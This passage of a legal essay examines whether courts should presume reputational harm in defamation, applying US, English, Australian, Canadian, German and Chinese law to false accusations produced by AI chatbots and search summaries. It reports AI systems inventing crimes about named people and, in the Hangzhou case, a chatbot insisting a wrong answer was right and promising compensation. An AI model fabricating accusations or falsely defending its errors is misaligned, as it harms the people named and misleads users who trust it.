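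Plese asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hold that the First Amendment requires proof of damage to reputation. Her lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Horwitz, Martin and Bursch, 2026) lists 29 states on her side and four, including Tennessee, on the other. Florida and Louisiana appear on both sides, and the list covers states that require reputational harm, which is different from refusing to presume it. Delaware is among the 29, for example, but Adams confirmed that claimants there can still sue for defamation per se without proving special damages. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026, which leaves the Tennessee rule in place and does not decide the question for other states.

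At least two other states have abandoned the presumption. The Arkansas Supreme Court held in *Little Rock Newspapers, Inc. v. Dodrill* (1983) that courts could not presume damage to reputation in any case. The same court abolished defamation per se in 1998 because it thought the exceptions unfair, according to *Arkansas Defamation Definition*, a guide by the law firm Kelly Warner Law. Missouri's highest court has required proof of actual damages in every defamation case since 1993, according to *Common-Law Requirements and the Abandonment of the Per Se/Per Quod Distinction* (2012), a chapter in a lawyers' handbook. The 1993 and 1998 decisions came after *Greenmoss*, so those courts cannot have thought that the Constitution required them to abandon the presumption. In 2026, Plese's lawyers still counted both states among those requiring proof of reputational harm.

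The constitutional rules look stable for now. Several justices have criticised *Sullivan*, but in March 2025 the Court declined to hear the casino developer Steve Wynn's request to overrule it. Benesch's *Defamation Dispatch* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, concludes that the basic standards remain firmly in place. The American Law Institute's new Restatement will not change them either. Robert Post, one of the two professors drafting it, told The ALI Adviser that it sets out the common law "pure and simple" and leaves the constitutional requirements aside. A state court that adopted every section would still have to follow *Gertz* on when it may presume harm.

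### Serious harm in England and Australia

The UK Parliament raised the threshold for everyone instead of distinguishing between kinds of claimant or topic. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, which applies in England and Wales, lets people sue over a statement only if it "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to their reputation. A business that trades for profit must show actual or likely serious financial loss.

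For several years judges disagreed about how this had affected the presumption. The test case was brought by Bruno Lachaux, a French engineer living in the United Arab Emirates. British newspapers had reported his former wife's allegations that he had been violent towards her and had taken their son. The Court of Appeal thought that the presumption had survived, and that section 1 only required the words to have a more serious tendency to injure. On that view, a judge could decide whether the words met the test largely by reading the article.

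In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court, in a judgment by Lord Sumption, rejected that view. The words "has caused" refer to something that happened, so the claimant must prove as a fact that the publication did serious harm, or probably will. Even a grave accusation may do no serious harm if it reaches nobody who matters to the claimant's reputation. A newspaper can now defeat a claim by showing that nobody believed the accusation it printed.

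Lachaux still won, without calling witnesses to say that they thought less of him. Sumption accepted that the trial judge could infer serious harm from the circumstances. The allegations were grave, and the newspapers had a large readership. At least one person in Britain who knew Lachaux had read the allegations, and others who knew him, or would come to know him, probably had too. The newspapers could not defend themselves by pointing out that other publications had made the same allegations.

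The English test thus gives a victim much of what the presumption used to give, provided that the accusation is serious and the audience large. The accusation against Ana is serious, and the small audience does not necessarily defeat her claim. In *Dhir v Saddler* (2017), which concerned words spoken at a church meeting, Mr Justice Nicklin held that in cases like this it matters more who heard the accusation than how many did. A judge could easily find that serious harm was likely if one of the twelve users was the head of a school where Ana had applied for a job, but she would probably lose if all twelve were strangers testing the chatbot with names from a directory. People seldom ask about a school bookkeeper by name without some reason, which helps her, but she still has to find out who the twelve users were.

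New South Wales, Victoria and other parts of Australia adopted a similar rule in July 2021. Serious harm to reputation is now an element that the claimant must prove, and a judge, not a jury, decides whether it exists. Either side can ask for that decision before the trial, and the judge should normally make it then. The claimant must also write to the publisher before suing and describe the serious harm. This could be difficult for someone in Ana's position, because she would have to describe the harm before she could use the court's procedures to find out which users had seen the chatbot's answer.

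### Canada

In *Hill v. Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to adopt the American actual malice rule and upheld an award of $1.6 million to a government lawyer falsely accused of misleading a judge. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), it created a defence for responsible reporting on matters of public interest but kept the presumptions of falsity and damage. Both apply once the claimant proves that defamatory words about her reached at least one other person. Slander outside the traditional categories still requires proof of special damages.

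In Canada, Ana would need only one of her twelve readers. Her damages would depend on how serious the accusation was and how far it had spread, so she should not expect anything like Hill's award.

In Ontario, presumed damage may not be enough when the defendant has spoken on a matter of public interest. Since 2015, such a defendant has been able to ask a judge to dismiss the case early. The claimant must then show, among other things, that the harm is serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting the speech. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada held that presumed damage is enough to establish that some harm exists, but judges must still weigh how serious it is. If an Ontario judge regarded the accusation against Ana as a matter of public interest, Ana would need evidence about her readers.

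## The argument for presuming harm, premise by premise

Courts in Kansas and Canada would treat Ana's claim in opposite ways. The case for the Canadian rule, which presumes harm, has four premises:

1. Wrongs of this type usually cause harm.
2. Victims struggle to prove the harm even when it is real.
3. Denying compensation to real victims is worse than paying some people who suffered nothing.
4. Courts can keep awards close to the real harm.

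The argument may succeed for one wrong and fail for another, because it depends on facts about how often each wrong does harm and how easily a victim can prove that harm.

### How often the wrong does harm

Two Chicago students made this argument in *Carey v. Piphus*, a school suspension case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. A principal suspended Jarius Piphus, a high school freshman, after seeing him pass an irregularly shaped cigarette to another student and smelling what he believed was marijuana. Another school suspended Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, for wearing an earring, which the principal associated with street gangs and Brisco called a symbol of black pride. Each got a 20-day suspension without a proper hearing, and neither offered evidence of how the lack of a hearing had harmed him. Their lawyers argued that an unfair procedure always causes distress, just as the gravest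 defamations always cause injury.

Justice Powell rejected the comparison. He noted that defenders of presumed damages thought such defamations "virtually certain to cause serious injury to reputation". A student who deserved his suspension might not care about the procedure, and might not even know that the school had skipped a step until he hired a lawyer. If he was upset, the suspension itself could be the reason, and the school owed him nothing for that because he deserved it. If the suspensions turned out to be justified, each student would get at most one dollar.

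Part of Powell's contrast does not hold for defamation by a chatbot. He wrote that the gravest defamations distress their victims immediately, which is usually true of a newspaper story. But Ana may not hear about the twelve conversations for years, and they cannot distress her until she does. Any harm before then is to her reputation.

Powell was also describing the defence of presumed damages without adopting it, and he cited no figures on how often false accusations do harm. The legal definition of defamation doesn't show how often they do either. As David Anderson, a law professor at the University of Texas, explains in *Rethinking Defamation*, courts ask whether a statement tends to lower a person in the eyes of others, and consider whether it actually did so only when they assess damages. American courts have held that a false report of someone's death is not defamatory, however much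 trouble it causes. The definition therefore covers statements that would probably hurt a reputation if people believed them, even if nobody did.

The answer also depends on what counts as harm. Most false accusations shown to a handful of readers probably cause none if harm means lost money, but the share that cause harm is much higher if it means that at least one reader now thinks worse of the victim. Zipursky (2024), in *Defamation, Presumed Damages, and Reputational Injury*, thinks that Powell's real worry was that nobody could say coherently what an injury to reputation is, apart from its consequences. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* announcement of the article, Zipursky answers with a broad account he calls "ideational", in which the injury lies in other people's ideas about a person. He concedes that presumed damages would be a problem on a narrower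 version of that account, but argues that the broad version fits the common law better. On the broad version, Ana has probably suffered an injury if some of the twelve users now think of her as a thief, even if none of them ever meets her. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it also makes the injury smaller, which matters when a court sets the award.

European competition law has a presumption of harm with better evidence behind it than the one in defamation law, which rests only on judges' sense of what accusations usually do. A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors, usually to fix prices or divide up customers. Article 17 of the EU's Directive 2014/104 requires national courts to presume that a cartel caused harm, and allows the cartel's members to prove otherwise. The economics consultancy Oxera, which led a study of antitrust damages for the European Commission in 2009,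 found that about 93% of the cartels in its sample had raised prices, by roughly 20% on average. The sample contained only cartels that had been discovered and studied, so the true share could be somewhat different.

The directive is also narrower than the defamation rule, which makes it easier to defend. It presumes that the cartel did harm but not how much, so a buyer still has to estimate the amount, and the judge may estimate it if precise figures are practically impossible to get.

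### Why real victims may have no proof

A buyer who suspects a cartel must work out what the price would have been without it, and the best evidence is in the cartel's own files. Ana's difficulty is that people who think less of her have little reason to tell her. An employer who asks a chatbot about her and then throws away her application will probably never say why. In *Carey*, Powell quoted a torts treatise that makes the same point, that libel and slander "work their evil in ways that are invidious and subtle".

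Distress is much easier to prove. Powell saw no particular difficulty in proving it, because the victim can testify, and family or colleagues can describe how she behaved. That was another reason to make Piphus and Brisco prove theirs. It also weakens the case for presuming harm in defamation, since *Gertz* allows a court to compensate proven anguish. In *Stachura*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the suspended teacher needed no presumed damages because the jury could already compensate him for his distress and other real losses. The same reasoning would count against presuming harm for someone who can prove months of sleepless nights.

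Anderson himself once wanted to abolish the presumption, arguing in a 1984 article that presumed damages were arbitrary and unnecessary. He thought the only legitimate purpose of defamation law was to compensate people for damaged reputations, so every claimant should have to prove that damage, though not necessarily a loss of money. This rule would be easier to meet than the old requirement of special damages. For example, a witness could testify that he had stopped recommending Ana, or her lawyer could commission a survey of parents at the school.

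Kansas now has much the same rule, and the case of the cosmetic surgeon Eric Swanson shows how it works. His schedule stayed full after the false reviews, which may mean that nobody believed them, or that some patients stayed away and others took their places. The evidence at trial could not show which, and under the rule a claimant loses when the evidence doesn't settle whether there was harm.

By 2006 Anderson had changed his mind, and two of his reasons in *Rethinking Defamation* are practical. A claimant who must prove damage to her reputation has to ask friends and colleagues to testify that they think less of her, which tempts them to exaggerate or lie. The jury then has to decide how much to believe them, and the best guide is usually how serious the accusation was. Anderson would let jurors infer the harm from the accusation without that testimony.

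Courts can get most of this saving without a presumption. In *Lachaux*, the English judge inferred serious harm from the circumstances, although English law requires the claimant to prove it. The two rules lead to different results when the facts support only a weak inference of harm. Twelve strangers read an answer about Ana, and nobody knows what they thought of it. Ana wins if the law presumes harm and probably loses if she must prove it. Anderson's practical reasons don't settle which result is better in a case like that, because they apply mainly when the harm is fairly obvious.

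### Denying victims or paying the unharmed

Civil courts usually treat wrongly holding a defendant liable and wrongly denying a claimant compensation as equally bad, which is why a claimant only has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. A rule that favours victims therefore needs a justification.

One reason is that the defendant has already done something wrong. By the time the court considers harm, Ana has proved that the defendant published a false statement and was at fault. If no one can tell whether the accusation hurt her, she can fairly argue that the defendant should bear that uncertainty. Another reason is deterrence. In *Stachura* the Court assumed that compensating victims for actual harm is ordinarily enough to discourage violations of constitutional rights. That is plausible when victims can prove their losses, but when most cannot, a careless company pays for only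 a fraction of the damage it does and has too little reason to be careful.

Presuming harm also lets people sue earlier. In his *Gertz* dissent at the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice White quoted the 1938 Restatement's view that the presumption was valuable because it let people expose a false rumour in court before it damaged them. A claimant who has to prove harm must wait until she has suffered some. Ana would rather correct the chatbot now than sue after a school turns her down.

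Paying people who lost nothing also has drawbacks. The larger one, as Powell warned in *Gertz*, is that fear of a big award suppresses true speech as well as false. A developer's easiest precaution might be to have its chatbot refuse questions about named people. That would protect Ana, but a parent could no longer ask it about a teacher who really had been convicted. The fault requirement limits this problem because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, but developers can't be sure in advance what a jury will consider reasonable.

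It is hard to measure how much a presumption adds to the fear. Anderson reports that American media companies faced an average of 27 libel trials a year in the 1980s, 18.8 in the 1990s and 13.8 in the first years of this century. In 2005 they faced 14 and won half. Those figures suggest that any one publisher is unlikely to face a large award, but they are a poor measure of caution, since nobody counts the stories that editors drop, and publishers also pay for lawyers and settlements in cases that never reach a jury. The figures also don't isolate the effect of presumed damages, which *Gertz* had already restricted before the 1980s.

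The Supreme Court gave priority to the danger to speech in *Gertz* but not in *Greenmoss*, where the topic was private. So the premise that denying victims compensation is worse has some support in American law, but only for speech of little public concern.

### Keeping awards near the harm

Critics of presumed damages find their best evidence in the size of awards, such as the $200,000 that a New Jersey jury gave two men it had found to be uninjured. In *Stachura* the danger was wider, because the trial judge had told jurors to consider the role the teacher's rights had played in the nation's history. Powell thought such instructions left juries free to choose arbitrary sums or punish unpopular defendants. He added that such unpredictable awards would be of little value even to claimants.

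Yet the same opinion contains a partial answer. American courts had long awarded substantial damages to people wrongly kept from voting, without evidence of any other loss. Powell explained these as presumed damages for a real but unquantifiable harm, the loss of a vote in a particular election. One of the decisions, from 1919, left the amount to juries on the ground that every juror knew from experience what a vote was worth. Jurors also have some idea of what it would be like to have an employer believe they had stolen money, but they have much less idea how much harm a false answer to twelve strangers does, so an award for that is closer to a guess.

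Justice Marshall, joined by three colleagues, wrote separately in *Stachura* that losing the chance to exercise a right can itself be a compensable injury if the award is proportional to the actual loss. He approved of an earlier appeals court decision in a case where FBI agents had disrupted political protests. That court allowed compensation for the lost opportunity to protest, apart from any distress, but only as far as the loss could reasonably be quantified. Under this approach, Ana's award would depend on facts such as how many readers there were and how likely they were to know her.

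A legislature could instead set the sum in advance, which removes the jury's guesswork but can still pay the wrong people. Suppose that ten people each prove they were falsely accused, that nine of them lost the equivalent of $10,000, and that none can prove a loss. If each is awarded $9,000, the defendants pay $90,000, which equals the harm they caused. Each real victim gets $1,000 too little, and the person who lost nothing gets $9,000. Now suppose that only one of the ten lost anything. The matching award is $1,000 each, so the real victim recovers a tenth of her loss and the other nine people get the remaining $9,000. The defendants pay the right total in both cases, but in the second most of the money goes to people who weren't hurt, so setting the right amount doesn't justify presuming harm when harm is rare.

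### A test for when to presume

The premises can be combined into a rough test. For any class of wrongs, such as false accusations of crime by chatbots, compare a rule that makes the claimant prove harm with a rebuttable presumption. Requiring proof turns away harmed people who lack evidence. A presumption pays unharmed people when the defendant cannot show that they are unharmed. The test needs five quantities:

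- h is the share of these wrongs that do harm.
- d is the chance that a harmed victim can prove the harm.
- r is the chance that the defendant can show that an unharmed claimant was unharmed.
- Cu is the cost of wrongly denying compensation to a harmed person.
- Co is the cost of wrongly awarding it to an unharmed one.

The law should presume harm if

h(1 − d)Cu > (1 − h)(1 − r)Co

The left side, h(1 − d), is the share of all cases in which a real victim would lose for lack of proof. The right side, (1 − h)(1 − r), is the share in which an unharmed person would collect. Nobody has measured d or r for false accusations, so the following figures are only an illustration, based on the assumptions that 30% of victims could prove their harm, that defendants could expose 20% of unharmed claimants, and that the two mistakes are equally bad.

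| Share of wrongs that do harm (h) | Wrongful denials per 100 cases if claimants must prove harm | Wrongful awards per 100 cases if the law presumes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93, Oxera's figure for cartels | 65 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 8 |
| 0.53 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 72 |

Under these assumptions, the two rules make the same number of mistakes when 0.7h = 0.8(1 − h), which gives an h of about 0.53. When h is higher, the presumption makes fewer mistakes.

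Powell's reasoning in *Carey* fits this form, although he used no numbers. If half of all unfair hearings caused distress and 80% of distressed students could prove it, requiring proof would wrongly turn away 10 students in every 100, and presuming harm would wrongly compensate 40 others. Defamation differs from a missing hearing partly in how often it causes harm and partly in how easily the victim can prove that harm.

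The break-even point depends heavily on the other assumptions. If wrongly denying a victim is twice as bad as wrongly paying someone, it drops to about 0.36. If wrongly paying someone is twice as bad, perhaps because large awards would silence true speech, it rises to 0.70. If the two errors are equally bad but defendants can expose 60% of unharmed claimants instead of 20%, it also falls to 0.36. A developer that keeps records of who received an answer might be able to do that, while Ana cannot. Giving victims better access to those records would raise the break-even point, because people who can prove their harm don't need a presumption.

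Cutting the size of awards has a limited effect on the comparison, because a smaller award reduces both the loss from each mistaken payment and the compensation each real victim receives. Smaller awards change the result mainly if large awards do special damage, for example by frightening publishers far more than the risk warrants, or if victims benefit most from the first few thousand dollars and a public finding of falsehood.

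A legislature using this test would have to watch how the presumption changes who sues, because h must be the share of harmed people among those who sue. Imagine 1,000 false accusations, of which 100 do harm. If all the harmed people sue and only 50 of the others do, two-thirds of the claimants are real victims and a presumption looks sensible. If the presumption then attracts the other 850, the share falls to 10%, and most of the people it pays were not harmed. Even a small fixed sum could have this effect if a law firm can file thousands of claims at little cost.

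The breadth of the class also matters. Averaging h over all AI errors about named people would be meaningless, since h is probably far higher for a fake nude that circulates among classmates than for an accusation that one stranger reads and forgets.

### If the affront is the injury

Some scholars think the calculation is irrelevant because the wrong injures the victim whatever happens next. The idea comes chiefly from Robert Post, now a drafter of the new Restatement. In *The Social Foundations of Defamation Law* (1986), he distinguished three concepts of reputation, which Arbel (2024), in *A Social Status Theory of Defamation Law*, summarises as property, honour and dignity. Post thought the law had never settled on one, and that this explains much of its confusion.

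The choice affects what a claimant must prove. If reputation is like property, a court should compare its value before and after publication, and a claimant who lost nothing should get nothing. If it is a matter of honour or dignity, publishing a false claim that someone is a thief already denies them the respect that members of a community owe one another. Anderson came round to this view in 2006 and gave it as his main reason for keeping the presumption. He now thought that defamation law also vindicates the victim's honour and enforces standards of civility, and that courts can do both without evidence of a loss.

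On this account h is effectively 1, since every proven wrong includes the injury, and showing that the twelve users laughed does not help the developer. But then the rule makes the wrong actionable without damage, so it is no longer a presumption.

Arbel objects that dignity cannot explain why defamation requires publication. Many of the worst humiliations happen in private, between an abusive partner and a victim or in a job interview, and defamation law does not cover them. If Ana is the only person who reads the chatbot's answer, she may feel just as insulted, but she has no claim. Arbel argues instead that defamation law protects social status, meaning a person's standing with other people. That explains the publication requirement, and it would let people sue without showing financial loss or personal offence. But a person's standing can only fall if somebody's opinion changes, so the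 theory brings back the question of how often readers believe what they read.

The dignity account faces a further difficulty with AI systems. A neighbour who calls Ana a thief shows contempt for her, but a language model that produces the same sentence has no opinion of her, and the developer's staff have probably never heard of her. She could reply that a company which publishes claims about millions of people without checking them treats all of them with disrespect. That is a reasonable complaint about carelessness, but carelessness is quite different from a personal insult. The dignity argument is stronger when a user deliberately makes a sexual image of someone, because the user has chosen to degrade that person.

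Even where the dignity argument works, it supports a different kind of award. If the injury is the affront, the amount should depend on how grave the accusation was and how badly the defendant behaved, and the number of readers should matter little. It would be odd to give Ana a sum meant to replace a lost career. *Stachura* also weighs against a large award, at least in suits over constitutional rights, because the Court treated nominal damages as the proper way to vindicate a right when the claimant cannot prove an injury.

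A dollar may be enough for claimants who mainly want a court to declare the accusation false. Arbel cites research by Randall Bezanson, who found that only 20% of libel plaintiffs said compensation was their motive, though Arbel cautions that nobody knows the figure for other kinds of lawsuit. People may also be reluctant to admit they want money. But few people can afford a lawsuit that ends in a dollar, and a company that expects to pay a dollar has little reason to change its product. A legislature that accepts the dignity argument could address both problems by setting a moderate fixed sum, which would not require a jury to value anybody's honour.

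## What courts have decided about accusations invented by AI

Nobody knows yet what a jury would award someone like Ana, because most of the American lawsuits over AI accusations are still at an early stage or ended there. Law professor Eugene Volokh counted the eighth and ninth of them in Reason magazine in June 2026. Several of the rulings are on motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to end a case before either side has gathered evidence. The judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so a claimant who survives the motion has proved nothing yet. The main exception is a Georgia case in which the judge ruled after seeing the evidence, and the claimant's own testimony rebutted the presumption of harm.

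### The claimant who said he had lost nothing

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He sat on the foundation's board and already had a press release and a copy of the complaint. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, ChatGPT accurately summarized parts of the complaint that he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online, but he kept trying, and it eventually told him that the lawsuit accused the foundation's treasurer, whom it named as Mark Walters, of embezzlement. Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that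 the answer was false.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation per se because the answer accused him of a crime. He conceded under oath that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any actual loss, but he still wanted presumed damages. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason held that his admission rebutted any presumption of harm.

Under the old common law, such an admission could only have reduced his award. Cason also had a second reason for refusing presumed damages, according to Eric Goldman's blog. The false answer concerned a matter of public interest, so the constitutional rule from *Gertz* required Walters to prove actual malice first. He would therefore have failed on harm even without his admission.

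He also lost on two other grounds. Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and ChatGPT had just told him that it could not open the link. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes her conclusion that this ground "alone is sufficient" to end the case.

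The remaining ground for the ruling was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such mistakes. Cason also ruled that he was a public figure, noting that his show drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment. Because he had not proved negligence, he could not prove actual malice either. Goldman, a law professor, thought the lawsuit was terrible but saw a problem with measuring care against the industry, since a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard.

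The case is a poor guide to Ana's because its facts are different. Walters knew who the only reader of the answer was and that this reader had not believed it. A headteacher who asked a chatbot about Ana would probably not have the court file to check the answer against. Ana could not truthfully testify that she had lost nothing, because she would not know whether she had.

### Fear as proof of harm

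Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, says that far more people saw false accusations against him. He alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 of them between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of assault in 2001, and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of these claims are true.

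Starbuck says that his children and colleagues received such answers. A woman asked him whether the assault allegations were real, and another person said they believed he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the U.S. Capitol. His largest figure, 2,843,917 users, came from Google's own AI, which supposedly admitted to giving that many people false information about him. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word. Judge Adams answered that Delaware asks at this stage only whether a claim is possible, which is a very low bar, and that the AI's figure might be true. But the chatbot could have invented the figure, as it invented an ex-wife, and Starbuck will need Google's records to show that anyone outside his circle saw these answers.

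Google also relied on *Walters* to argue that Starbuck had to show that readers believed the accusations. Adams rejected this too, because Delaware law does not require a claimant to prove belief. It is enough that a reader would understand the statement as damaging. Whether it mattered to liability what the twelve users believed could therefore depend on which state Ana sued in.

The last issue in the opinion was harm. Starbuck had sued for defamation per se, which Delaware still recognises. Google replied that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, should govern. Tennessee has not presumed harm since *Nichols*, and Google said Starbuck had not described any specific injury to his reputation or enough distress. Delaware judges choose between two states' laws only if the choice would change the result, so Adams asked whether the claim would survive in Tennessee, where distress is enough to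 establish harm.

Starbuck says he fears that someone who believes the accusations will attack him or his family, and that the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator, has made the fear worse. He also says that the FBI is investigating death threats against him and that the police recently arrested a person for threatening to kill him. Adams found this account of his distress sufficient for the claim to proceed under Tennessee law. Google had not argued that the claim failed under Delaware law, so she did not need to choose between the two states' laws.

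Adams found that Starbuck had alleged an ordinary kind of harm. She did not hold that courts should presume harm from an AI accusation. The choice between Tennessee and Delaware law could come up again if the case reaches a jury. Under Tennessee law, he would have to prove that the AI's answers caused his distress. That may be difficult because people were already threatening Starbuck, a well-known activist, for other reasons, and Google can argue that he would have been afraid anyway. Under Delaware law, he might recover for damage to his reputation without that proof.

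Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so the company can still argue otherwise later.

### A life sentence for the wrong man

James Keene went to prison in the 1990s after pleading guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs. He helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon, and later wrote a memoir that became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. In 2025, people who searched Google for "Jimmy Keene net worth" got AI Overviews reporting that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The system may have confused him with Hall. Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claim.

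Reason reported that on 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let Keene's claim proceed on three of the four summaries he complained of. The fourth said that Keene had a conviction for drug trafficking, which is close to his actual record. Keene alleges that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the four summaries.

Google cited *Walters* again, but Durkin thought the two situations were wholly different. Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to write something and had received repeated signs that the result might be false. A person who types a name into Google is looking for facts, and Google itself describes its search engine as a way to "connect a user most efficiently to relevant and reliable information". Google also argued that readers could have followed the summary's link to Wikipedia and found the mistake. Durkin reasoned that the link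 made the summary look better supported, which gave readers less reason to check.

Keene pleads a single count of defamation per se but also asks for special damages. The presumption of harm may matter less to his case than the need to prove actual malice. According to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on the news site Bot Mutiny, the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he cannot win anything without that proof, however much harm he shows.

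The same is true of Starbuck and was true of Walters. Rulings in their cases therefore cannot show what would happen to a private person who can prove carelessness but no loss. That is the most important question for Ana, and the answer depends on whether her case is more like *Gertz* or *Greenmoss*.

The two suits that Volokh counted in June raise a different difficulty. Sergii Grybniak, who ran a cryptocurrency business, sued Google and xAI because their chatbots allegedly said that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A judge ruled against him on registration but left the fraud charge undecided, and he settled with the agency, paying a $100,000 penalty without admitting wrongdoing.

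If that is what the chatbots said, they overstated Grybniak's record, but the true part alone might have put off a potential business partner. The same goes for Keene, whose memoir describes his time in prison. A court that presumed harm from the whole answer would make the developer pay for some damage caused by the truth. In such cases the presumption should cover at most the harm that the false version added to the accurate one, which a jury would find hard to value. A court would not have to separate the two for Ana, who has no record.

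### Claimants who can name the customer

Wolf River Electric, the solar company that an AI Overview linked to a nonexistent lawsuit, is in a much better position to prove harm. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers told the company they had backed out after reading on Google that Wolf River had settled a case with the state's attorney general. The complaint identifies one customer by contract number. On 5 March 2025, this customer asked Wolf River about the accusations and cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive said they were false.

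Someone read the accusation, believed it over a denial, and withdrew a known sum, which is the evidence that Ana lacks. Volokh considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company has tangible losses and does not appear to be a public figure (*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

Even so, Wolf River asked for presumed damages on top of its actual losses, probably because it could not account for most of the losses it claimed by naming customers. The complaint describes specific lost business worth many hundreds of thousands of dollars, but in March 2025 the company's lawyers put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and by June they estimated the total at between $110 million and $210 million. To recover the difference, Wolf River would need either an expert's estimate of the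 customers who read the summary and never called, or a presumption that such customers existed.

No judge has yet ruled on any of that. The only decision reported so far concerned which court should hear the case. Google had 30 days to move it from a Minnesota state court to a federal one, starting when it could tell that more than $75,000 was at stake. Google learned this on 14 March from the letter demanding $24.7 million, but waited until 9 June to try to move the case. In January 2026 a federal judge, Jeffrey Bryan, sent it back to the state court.

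Canadian courts still presume damage in defamation cases, but Ashley MacIsaac could also name a specific loss. MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, discovered in December 2025 that a Google AI Overview described him as a convicted sex offender. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologised publicly. He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million.

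MacIsaac was lucky to find out about the summary, just as Greenmoss Builders was lucky that its bank told its president about the false credit report. If the organisers had quietly booked another musician, he might never have known. His case could have shown how much a Canadian judge would award, beyond the loss from one concert, for any bookings he lost without being told. But he ended the lawsuit on 29 July 2026, according to the local radio station 105.9 The Region (2026), so no court ruled on it.

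Two of the American suits also stopped before any judge considered harm. Jeffery Battle, whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name, had to take his complaint to private arbitration instead of court. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* found no outcome on the court's docket. The same article reports that Starbuck's earlier lawsuit, against Meta, ended in a settlement after about four months. Companies have good reason to settle with the claimants who have the best evidence, so the decisions that courts publish may come disproportionately from weaker cases such as Walters's.

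### Orders to stop and orders to apologise

A claimant who wants only to stop the accusation, and not to recover money, may not have to prove harm. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial, against Google in case 26 O 869/26. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the judgment in detail. The claimants were two publishers from the same group. In January, a search for one publisher's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "fraud scheme", had returned an AI Overview that described the publisher as known for disreputable practices. The summary claimed, among other things, that the publisher trapped customers in subscriptions and billed them after phone calls that never took place.

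The court prohibited Google from repeating these claims. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for Google's managers. Such a fine punishes disobedience of the order and does not compensate anyone for past harm. The court didn't award damages, so the publishers did not have to identify a reader who had cancelled a subscription.

Such an order would keep a thirteenth user from seeing the accusation against Ana, but it would not help with the twelve who had already seen it, and she could ask for it only once she knew about the accusation. These orders are also harder to get before trial in the United States, because courts there are wary of banning speech before they have found it unlawful.

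The judges had to decide whether the claims were Google's own statements, a point Google has so far conceded for argument's sake in Delaware. Google said it merely gathered what other websites had written. The judges disagreed, because the summary arranged material under its own headings and linked the publishers to other companies in ways that none of the cited pages did. Only Google controls the software that did this. They added that a victim would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the false claim appeared only in the summary.

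German courts had usually treated search engines more leniently, reasoning that people cannot use the internet without them, but the Munich judges thought people could manage perfectly well without AI Overviews. German courts still examine whether a summary is accurate. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court had refused plastic surgeons an injunction over an AI Overview about a medical procedure because it found the text accurate when read as a whole. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false one.

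The Munich order is not final. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Google intends to appeal, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was contesting the order in mid-June. A higher court could reject the reasoning about Google's own speech, the part that would matter most to later claimants.

Chinese courts have ruled both ways, partly because the facts differed so much. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the address of a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot generated replies insisting that the answer was right and promising ¥100,000 (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The user sued for damages, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that neither side appealed. The court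 treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so, as Sixth Tone explains, users must prove both that the developer was at fault and that the mistake caused actual harm.

The developer argued that the user could show no compensable loss, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. Requiring proof of loss seems fair for a wrong address that the user could check. It would be harsh for a conviction invented by AI, but the Hangzhou court was not considering such a case.

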